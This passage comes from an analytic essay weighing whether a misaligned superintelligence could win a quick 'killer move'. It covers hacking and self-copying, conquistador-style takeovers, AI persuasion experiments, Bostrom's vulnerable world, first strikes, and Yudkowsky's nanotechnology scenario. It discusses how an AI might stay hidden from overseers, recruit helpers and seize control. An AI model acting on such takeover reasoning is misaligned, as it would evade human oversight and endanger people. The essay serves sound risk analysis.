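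On another forum page, *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, one commenter expects an AI to avoid schemes that depend on emotionally manipulating a network of people, because too many random things happen to people. A second commenter agrees but wonders whether plans that avoid chaos exist, "even in theory". Any killer move would be such a plan.

Barak and Edelman's argument does little to rule out killer moves, because it addresses schemes too long and intricate for humans to follow. A LessWrong commenter replies that an AI with no advantage at such schemes would instead choose a short plan in a field where it was much better than people, such as breaking into computers and spreading copies of its code. Barak and Edelman list hacking and technology research among the jobs that would suit AI. A large advantage in one such field could be enough for an AI to win quickly.

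Barak answers that hacking is a well-specified task. People already catalogue and score security vulnerabilities, so an AI with no long-term goals could learn to find them, and the defenders would have such AIs too. Preparation is another difficulty for the attacker. Barak and Edelman's examples of long-term planning include setting up companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories without anyone noticing. A killer move that required a secret laboratory would still depend on this kind of planning.

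Small advantages in prediction can still be valuable against a rival. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* accepts that a machine could dominate trading by predicting the stock market five seconds further ahead than its competitors. It also estimates that a chess player who found a better move than the opponent 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

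### What Swedish army tests say about leaders

If strategy rewards analytical ability, the people who run large organisations should have a lot of it. Barak and Edelman test this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later careers. The scores appear to have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of people would score between 3 and 7.

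| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
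| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on intelligence tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They add that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if the job required it.

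The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Among chief executives, average scores rise steadily with the size of the firm, so the men who run the most complicated organisations also score highest. The heads of large firms score almost the same as lawyers and judges. Doctors may do so well partly because medical schools choose students by their grades, while politicians don't have to pass an exam to enter parliament.

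Leaders are also chosen for other qualities, which lowers their average intelligence score even if intelligence is useful at every level. AI Impacts uses charisma as an example. Suppose boards pick the top one in a thousand candidates on a total that combines cognitive ability with everything else they want, and the two are unrelated. The people chosen will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total. If they average only 0.85 on cognitive ability, each standard deviation of cognitive ability must add about a quarter of a standard deviation to the total. A candidate who was average in every other way would then need a cognitive score about 12 standard deviations above the mean to be chosen, while the smartest of eight billion people would score a little over six.

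The Swedish figures are therefore compatible with a superintelligence being able to reach the top through intelligence alone, even if no human could. They don't show that it could, because nobody knows whether extra ability keeps helping at the same rate so far beyond the human range. AI Impacts seems right that Barak and Edelman give good reasons to expect a smaller gap in strategic skill than people often assume, but not a gap near zero.

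### Humans and other animals

People who expect intelligence to go much further than this often compare humans with other species. Humans are not the strongest or fastest animals, but their actions determine whether most large animals live or die. One comment on *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* describes human hunting from a cheetah's point of view. A cheetah catches its prey by sprinting, while humans throw things at the same animal or follow it until it collapses from the heat. The human methods look clumsy to a cheetah, but they work, and general intelligence lets humans invent them.

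Barak and Edelman think that culture explains more of human success than individual intelligence does. Humans are far better than chimpanzees at passing on what they know, so each generation can start from what earlier ones learned. They say Newton didn't need to be cleverer than Archimedes to achieve more, because he lived later. They compare humans to computers that can run any program. Such a computer can in principle calculate whatever a more elaborate one can, given enough memory and time. But a laptop would finish the same program sooner than a suitably designed mechanical calculator, and speed matters a great deal in a conflict.

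Human history mostly supports the cultural account of our power over nature. People with brains about as good as ours lived as hunter-gatherers for a very long time, and much of that power is recent. Individual ability must still have mattered, since a chimpanzee raised with access to human culture does not learn engineering.

The cultural account is less clearly reassuring about AI. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens, or fragments of words, in a year, and that developers will train future AIs on a trillion or so. That is about half a million years of reading (they say five million, which is ten times too high). An AI starts with much of humanity's written culture, and copies of it can share what they learn more completely than people can. But it lacks the parts of culture that nobody writes down, and the workshops and supply chains that put knowledge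 to use.

The comparison is also weak evidence about how quickly an AI could win. Humans became dominant over thousands of generations, while competing with animals that could not notice a long-term threat and organise against it. This shows that a more intelligent species can win, but a killer move would have to work far faster and against people, who can do both.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

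In the early sixteenth century, small groups of Europeans defeated large states within a few years. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small AI with modest advantages might do something similar.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon (Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon). He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's palace and tried to rule through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés beat it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital, Tenochtitlán, then drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city.

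Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and captured him there. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He had largely succeeded by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannon.

Kokotajlo does not think technology is enough to explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He attributes the rest to the diplomatic and strategic skill the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. They knew when they could get away with breaking a promise, and their opponents, who had never met anything like them, often misjudged what they would do. On this view, an AI would need roughly the same advantage over its opponents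 that Cortés had over his, but not nanotechnology or irresistible powers of persuasion.

The main historical objection is disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlán. In Peru, smallpox had spread south ahead of Pizarro and killed the previous emperor and his heir, and the historian Jared Diamond blames it for the civil war Pizarro found when he arrived. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had already held their emperor captive and fled the city, and that it killed his allies as well. Although an empire that has lost nine tenths of its people may still outnumber 168 soldiers by thousands to one, the dead include commanders and farmers, and the survivors may have no one whose orders they accept.

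Afonso's campaign is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because plague played no part in it. But it was a more limited achievement, since Afonso wanted to hold ports, not to rule the empires behind them. He also had more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro did.

Local allies were at least as important as disease. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, about one in every 80 to 200 soldiers on the Spanish side was a Spaniard. Cortés won by leading a rebellion of people who already resented Aztec rule, and then betrayed them. Kokotajlo draws the same lesson and suggests that a takeover might begin as a war between human factions, in which one side's AI advisers gradually become its real rulers. A weak party could plausibly gain power this way, but it would need a divided society and many willing helpers, and the fighting in Mexico took two years.

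Pizarro's ambush is closer to a killer move. By capturing the emperor, he paralysed an empire whose people were unwilling to risk their ruler's life. Even so, a later ruler, Manco Inca, escaped the Spanish and destroyed four columns of reinforcements, and the Spanish took decades to establish full control. The empire was vulnerable because so much of its authority rested with one man, which is less true of most modern states and not true of humanity as a whole.

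Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, but in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* he reports that further reading about the conquests has not changed his overall opinion. He found Afonso by looking for a third success to go with the other two, and he takes the ease of finding one as evidence of a pattern. The conquests show that a large resource advantage does not guarantee safety, but to estimate how often a small force can overcome one, someone would also have to count the expeditions that failed.

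### What current AI can do to people's opinions

Barak and Edelman were especially sceptical that an advantage in intelligence helps much with manipulation. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows this. A LessWrong reader replied that he was much better at getting a bone from a dog than another dog would be. Researchers have since tested the question on adults.

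*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that has since been revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in opinion with the change after a non-political chat with an AI.

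The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm took part in the third experiment.

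| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. After Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for luck, no individual human in the first two experiments beat the AI's average.

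The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It had normally written 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across humans and AIs, groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at telling which ones were false.

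So the AI won by giving people more reasons than a human could type in the same time, not by finding the perfect words for each listener. This makes AI Impacts' point about unpredictable brains less reassuring, because the method doesn't require simulating anyone's brain. It also resembles AlphaStar's success in StarCraft, where speed won battles that strategy might not have.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

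Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers made a new offer of £1 to give or keep, they found no sign that either the AI or the humans had a lasting effect on donations.

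These results are hard to reconcile with Barak and Edelman's general scepticism about manipulation, but they fall far short of mind control. The participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and they were talking to strangers about matters on which they had little or nothing to lose by changing their minds. A plotting AI would need something quite different, such as a technician willing to break the law and keep quiet about it for months, and an average shift of 13 points is little evidence of whether it could find one. If it could hold a million conversations at once, it might not need to be especially persuasive to find someone willing, but each person who refused might report it.

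A 14-minute conversation is also a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense, so it doesn't test their main claim. Forecasting tournaments could test it more directly, because organisers can sort questions by how far ahead forecasters have to predict. If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI's lead over good human forecasters should shrink as the questions move from next week to next year, and eventually vanish. Long simulations in which an AI runs a business test whether it can stick to a plan and keep its accounts in order over thousands of decisions. A high score would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that the AI could cope with people who grow suspicious and call the police, because the simulations don't include that kind of resistance.

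## Whether the world is fragile

A party with few resources can win quickly only if a small, well-chosen attack can do damage that the other side cannot contain or repair. Skill helps the party find such an attack, but only if one exists. The best-known argument that society may be this fragile comes from Bostrom, and it concerns technology in general.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

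Bostrom's main example alters the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on physics would have led thousands of students to guess at the reason, and no government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

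Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from committing a serious crime. The world also has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

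Even if the world is fragile, there may be no killer move. An event could kill 1.2 billion people and leave nobody in charge, or it could require thousands of separate attackers.

Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be dangerous mainly because of the number of attackers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. One of them acting alone could hardly devastate civilisation, because he would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without being caught. If each bomb took five people a year to make, most cities would probably survive. But if five people could make a germ in a year that would kill billions after a single release, only one group would have to succeed. Such a germ would be much closer to a killer move, although it might also kill the people who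 released it.

Bostrom also imagines a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. Nobody there has the power to destroy civilisation, but billions of people each have a reason to do a little damage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe, such as an open takeover, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions add up until they cross critical thresholds. A society could be very vulnerable to accumulating disruptions even if nobody could win quickly.

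Finally, civilisation might destroy itself by accident. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment starts a process that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two forms of lithium would not contribute. An attacker who wants to keep living on Earth would gain nothing from an accident that destroys it.

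### The safe first strike

The closest thing to a killer move is a powerful state's ability to destroy its rival without suffering retaliation. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could be fairly sure of hitting back after a surprise attack, largely because neither could find the other's missile submarines. War plans from before then show that the United States was much more inclined to strike first in a crisis.

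Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear technology differs in three ways. Submarines are easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys other weapons over a wider area. Missile launches are very hard to detect, so a country under attack cannot fire its own missiles before it loses them. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and survive almost unharmed. War could start even if neither side wanted it, because each would have good reason to fear that the other was about to attack.

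A large advantage to striking first can rule out a peaceful deal. This follows from the bargaining model of war, which Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to conflict between people and AIs. In the model, both sides should usually prefer a deal because war destroys things. Suppose two equal sides are arguing over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to get 40 from fighting, and any split that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than war. Now suppose that whoever strikes first wins 90 per cent of the time. Striking first is then worth 80 to either side. No division of 100 can give both sides 80, so under any deal at least one side would expect to gain more by striking first.

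Goldstein adds that agreements are hard to keep when one side is growing stronger, because everyone expects that side to demand new terms later. An AI whose abilities were rising fast would be in this position. People would have a reason to act against it while they still could, which would give it a reason to act first. Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, since a far stronger system would lose so little in a war that the model would no longer apply.

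A safe first strike would be over before the victim could respond, and it would leave the attacker in control. But Bostrom's attackers are superpowers that already have thousands of warheads. A newly escaped AI would first have to acquire something comparable, and his example doesn't show how a weak party could do this. An attacker might also wrongly believe that a first strike would be safe. Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, including the attacker's.

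Governments also noticed this danger and spent heavily to reduce it. For a while, the United States kept some bombers in the air at all times, and both sides built submarines. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed missiles on road vehicles, which are harder to hit than missiles in silos. So the world can become less fragile within a couple of decades when people understand the threat, but a misaligned system would try to keep them from understanding it.

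### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this view, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present forms of government. Nielsen regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range, and says he implicitly believed the friendly one for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's seriously.

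The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks the urn is too crude because it treats invention as random. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people can spot dangerous branches before they reach them. The criticism is a little unfair to Bostrom, who suggests that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour and that elastic bands may join some of them. But a good map would be especially useful here, because it would replace "something nobody has thought of" with a list of branches that people could examine.

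Ćirković anticipates the objection that the most surprising technologies are those least connected to present knowledge. He answers that experts have often declared something impossible a few decades before engineers did it. That may be a good defence of mapping, but people who believe in killer moves could use the same argument just as well.

He also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual by resisting totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalises many people in that group. Bostrom's paper gives a reason to expect little from this. Nobody knows whether a black ball would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so Bostrom treats each tenfold step in between as about equally likely. The number of willing killers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten. Halving the residual shrinks it by only about 0.3 of a tenfold step (log10(2)). If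 the uncertainty covers three to six steps, the risk falls by only 5 to 10 per cent. A misaligned AI has its own motive, so the number of hateful people matters even less in that case.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes a more direct challenge, arguing that new inventions also bring antidotes to dangerous ones. For example, better vaccines and protective equipment would make an engineered disease less dangerous, and stronger buildings would reduce the danger from nuclear weapons that were easy to make. If every dangerous technology has an antidote that can be invented, people should pursue many inventions at once, and quickly, so that the antidote is more likely to arrive in time.

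The size of this benefit depends on how much time people have. Suppose an urn holds 100 inventions, including one black ball and its antidote, and civilisation ends if the black ball comes out first. Drawing one ball at a time gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Drawing ten at a time reduces this only to about 45 per cent, because the two balls rarely come out together. With ten such pairs and one draw at a time, the chance of drawing every antidote before its black ball is one in 1,024. Fast progress helps much more if civilisation can survive for some years after the black ball appears, as the essay also argues. A killer move would not allow those years, and an AI would not have to draw at random, since it could wait for a weapon whose antidote was not ready.

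Other critics object mainly to Bostrom's remedies, which include very intensive policing. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. They fear that emergency powers claimed on behalf of humanity would mostly serve the already powerful. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* adds that a global surveillance state would probably increase the overall risk of catastrophe.

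In a forum discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one reader replies that critics often misread Bostrom, who says only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious release could kill billions of people, and that the case for it is as strong as that hypothesis is probable. The reply is sound, and disliking surveillance is no evidence that the world is safe without it. But the critics' concern matters for AI, because Bostrom's surveillance tags depend on AI to interpret the recordings, and a misaligned system that took over the network would have access to everyone's location and plans.

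### Whether at least one move must work

Many people who can't name a convincing killer move still think there must be one. The world allows far more actions than a chessboard, and people have explored very few of them. One LessWrong commenter compares humanity's skill at real life to that of a four-year-old who is playing their third game of chess and forgets half the rules.

Nielsen gives an example of how a whole civilisation could miss such a danger. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nothing there burns, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that would spread across the sands and consume everything in its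 path. Until then, the planet's inhabitants would find the idea of such a fire absurd.

This shows that a world can be fragile without anyone knowing it, but it gives no reason to think that ours is. Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, but a player who is a queen down almost certainly has no winning plan against correct replies. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes the same point with the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* that cadets cannot win. Having many options should reassure an attacker only if a reasonable share of them work. But human defenders make mistakes, as the Leela odds bots showed, so a killer move would only have to beat the replies people would find in time.

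The argument looks strong even when each move is unlikely to work. With 100 independent candidates and a 1 per cent chance for each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 500 candidates it is over 99 per cent. So someone can think that every particular story about an AI takeover is very unlikely to be right and still expect at least one of them to be right.

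But if every candidate move depends on the AI staying hidden while it prepares, and the chance of that is 10 per cent, the total cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many moves there are. If the 1 per cent for each move already includes the risk of discovery, each move has a 10 per cent chance of working once the AI has stayed hidden, and the total for 100 moves is very close to 10 per cent. If the 1 per cent applies only to an AI that has stayed hidden, the total is a tenth of 63 per cent, or about 6 per cent.

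Real cases usually mix the two patterns. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold or if a third holds alone. Suppose one more move is available that doesn't need secrecy and has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. The limit rises from 10 per cent to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. Someone who wants to show that AI takeover is likely would therefore gain more from one good plan that doesn't need secrecy than from many more that do.

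Uncertainty about whether the world is fragile can also make the moves' chances of success correlated. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is fragile, in which case each of the 100 moves has a 10 per cent chance of working, and that otherwise none of them can work. Each move still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 10 per cent. Anyone unsure whether the world is fragile should therefore not calculate that chance as if the moves were independent, which would give 63 per cent.

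Counting moves is also misleading when many of them are variations on one idea. *Counting arguments and AI* observes that most things that work are similar to other things that work. Hands and feet have much the same bones, and the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 per cent alike. Forty designs for a self-copying machine are probably closer to one candidate than to forty, because whatever stops one is likely to stop the rest. But an attacker with a design that nearly works could also get it working through small changes, without searching through all possible designs.

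Kaj Sotala argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that AI risk has several pathways, each of which could be enough, though people often treat it as a chain in which every link must hold. In another part of the series, he sets out four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and says that they don't exclude one another. For example, an AI that had gradually gained power could later discover how to gain much more. This is correct, but pathways that don't exclude one another may still share an obstacle, so they need not be independent.

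The dispute over the arithmetic reflects a disagreement about who has to prove what. Believers in killer moves want sceptics to rule out every possible move, including those nobody has imagined, while sceptics want believers to name one and show that it would work. Anyone who says that a superintelligence would almost certainly win quickly ought to defend either a particular move or the assumption of independence, and anyone who says there is no danger ought to identify an obstacle that would stop even unknown moves. Neither side has done this convincingly. Sotala needs to establish less, because he is giving advice on safety, and a pathway can be worth blocking even if it is unlikely. He advises dealing with all the pathways, but making it harder for an AI to hide would weaken many of them at once.

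### What large shocks have done

Another way to judge fragility is to look at what has happened when something went badly wrong.

| Shock | Damage | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | Killed between a third and a half of the population | England still had fewer people 200 years later, but its government survived |
| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | Crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers | About 99 per cent of the company's Windows systems were running again within ten days |
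| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Cut off nearly all power in mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds | Operators restored the grid in about 16 hours |

The Black Death easily passes Bostrom's threshold for devastation in the countries it reached. But the English Crown was issuing laws to hold down wages by 1349, and England and France fought a major battle at Poitiers in 1356. Surviving labourers eventually earned more than their parents had. A society can lose a huge share of its people and still collect taxes and raise armies, so an attacker who wanted to end all resistance would have to do much more than kill many people. The comparison is imperfect because most medieval Europeans lived near the fields that fed them, while modern cities depend on deliveries from far away.

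Two recent failures show how easily damage can spread through a modern system. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update to software that had deep access to its customers' computers, and the computers crashed almost at once. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers were affected, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In Spain and Portugal, rising voltage caused power stations to disconnect, which made the problem worse for those still connected, until the grid failed. Engineers restarted it using hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco.

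Both systems were fragile in that a small fault did damage over a wide area, but people repaired them quickly, partly because most things around them still worked. The technicians who fixed the computers had electricity and telephones, and Spain had neighbours with power to spare. An attack that struck everywhere at once would remove this help.

The usual reply to such examples is that accidents, unlike attacks, aren't targeted and don't recur while people are making repairs. Nielsen gives a general reason to take this reply seriously. He argues that even billions of years of chance would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, while someone who understood the material could go straight to the dangerous ones. He is answering the claim that if a truly catastrophic form of matter were easy to make, nature would have produced it by now. By the same reasoning, a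 long record of accidents that society survived is weak evidence about what a well-informed enemy could find.

War is a better test, because the attacker chooses the targets. In August and October 1943, American bombers attacked the factories at Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which nearly every weapon and vehicle needed. The bombers suffered heavy losses and did not return in force until February 1944. By then the Germans had moved machinery, drawn on stocks and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later found no evidence that the attacks had a measurable effect on essential war production. However, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, said after the war that rapid, repeated raids would have halted production within months.

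So the attackers needed both a well-chosen target and the strength to keep hitting it. An AI might break into computers repeatedly with little effort, but a weak party would find it much harder to repeat any attack that used up aircraft, materials or human helpers. Even repeated damage may not be decisive. Plague returned to England in 1361 and many times afterwards, and the population kept falling for decades, but the state did not collapse.

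### The forged banknotes

The dispute over Operation Bernhard is about whether people can repair rules the way they repair machines. During the Second World War, the SS made prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp forge British banknotes. An early plan was to drop the notes over Britain, but the Germans mainly used them to pay agents and buy supplies.

The LessWrong commenter who sees the scheme as a near miss says he has examined central banks and constitutions as a security engineer would and found them badly designed. He thinks they have survived because no inhuman opponent has ever tried to destroy them. By his account, the Germans could have secretly enriched the worst people in Britain, in growing amounts, until prices and contracts stopped making sense, but they held back. Another reader pointed out that the article he linked doesn't clearly support this account.

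His main opponent says he assumes people must keep obeying society's rules whatever happens. By the same reasoning, a way to turn lead into gold would have wrecked any economy whose money was backed by gold. In practice, the government would have stopped backing its currency with gold.

Britain's experience supports the opponent. In 1943 the Bank of England stopped issuing notes of £10 and above, and it later replaced the £5 note. This was inconvenient, but the monetary system survived. The Bank had time to act, though, and people trusted and obeyed the state behind it. An attacker who corrupted the bank and tax records as well as the currency would make it much harder to work out who owned what. Even then, a government could ration food and issue new money while it sorted out the claims, as long as there was still food and somebody to distribute it.

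## Whether self-replicating nanotechnology is physically possible

Britain could replace its banknotes because it still had a government and people who obeyed it, but Yudkowsky's best-known example of a killer move would leave nobody to repair the damage. In *AGI ruin: a list of lethalities* (2022), he imagines a superintelligence that starts with little more than an internet connection. It emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a primitive factory, which builds better machinery. That machinery makes "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The wind spreads them around the world, and they hide in people's bloodstreams until they all attack at a set time.

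Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better. He chose nanotechnology because he thinks detailed analysis has already shown what is physically attainable. The plan must be physically possible to serve as a lower bound.

Readers of an essay by titotal disagreed about what would follow if self-replicating nanotechnology were impossible. Some thought people should worry a little less about a misaligned AI winning quickly. Others thought nanotechnology was only ever an illustration, because such an AI would have other ways to win. But if the people warning of a quick win chose nanotechnology as their clearest example, ruling it out should weaken their case somewhat.

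### Drexler's nanofactory

Most of the detailed analysis comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a tool holds a reactive molecule and pushes it against a chosen spot until a bond forms. The tool then withdraws, leaving some atoms behind, and picks up another load. A machine that repeated this many times could build gears, bearings, motors and computers with every atom in its intended place. This kind of manufacturing is called molecular nanotechnology.

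The tool has to be stiff, because at room temperature everything on this scale shakes. If *k* is the tool's stiffness, *T* the temperature and *k*B Boltzmann's constant, the tip typically strays from its average position by

σ = √(*k*B*T*/*k*).

At room temperature, thermal shaking would move a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tool would nearly always reach the right one. A tool 100 times less stiff would stray by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the wrong atom. Cooling a tool to 4 degrees above absolute zero would reduce the shaking to about a ninth of its room-temperature value.

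This is why Drexler's followers want to build with diamond and similar materials, in which strong covalent bonds (shared pairs of electrons) run in every direction. They call these materials diamondoid. Chemists normally use the word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in 2000, also applies it to carbon nanotubes and sapphire.

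The group's goal was a nanofactory, a machine perhaps small enough to sit on a desk. It would need electricity, cooling, and a supply of simple fuels such as natural gas or acetylene. Millions of tiny production lines would make parts and pass them to larger ones for assembly. Since the nanofactory would be made of the same materials as its products, it could also make another nanofactory.

Yudkowsky's machines would have to be far more independent than a nanofactory. People would supply a nanofactory with clean ingredients and power, and early versions would probably work in a vacuum. A diamondoid bacterium, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, would have to find its own ingredients in damp, dusty air, collect its own energy and keep its working parts clean, so a working nanofactory would not prove that diamondoid bacteria are possible. But an attacker might not need them, because a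 stationary nanofactory could make enormous numbers of weapons that did not reproduce.

### Sixty doublings

Self-replication would remove the need for a large factory at the start. A machine weighing one picogram, a trillionth of a gram, would be about as heavy as a bacterium. Starting from one such machine, it would take about 60 doublings to produce a tonne of them (10^18 picograms). If the machines doubled in number every hour, that would take about 60 hours.

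The machines would weigh only a gram in total after 40 hours and a kilogram after 50, so they would be easy to hide for most of that time. The doubling time matters much more than the size of the first batch. Starting with a million machines would save only 20 hours, while doubling once a day would make the process take two months.

The bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in a rich broth. At that rate, a single cell would grow into a tonne of bacteria in about 20 hours. *E. coli* doesn't overrun the Earth because it runs out of food, poisons itself with its waste and gets eaten. Any replicator could grow exponentially in the same way, but only while it has enough energy and materials and its heat can escape.

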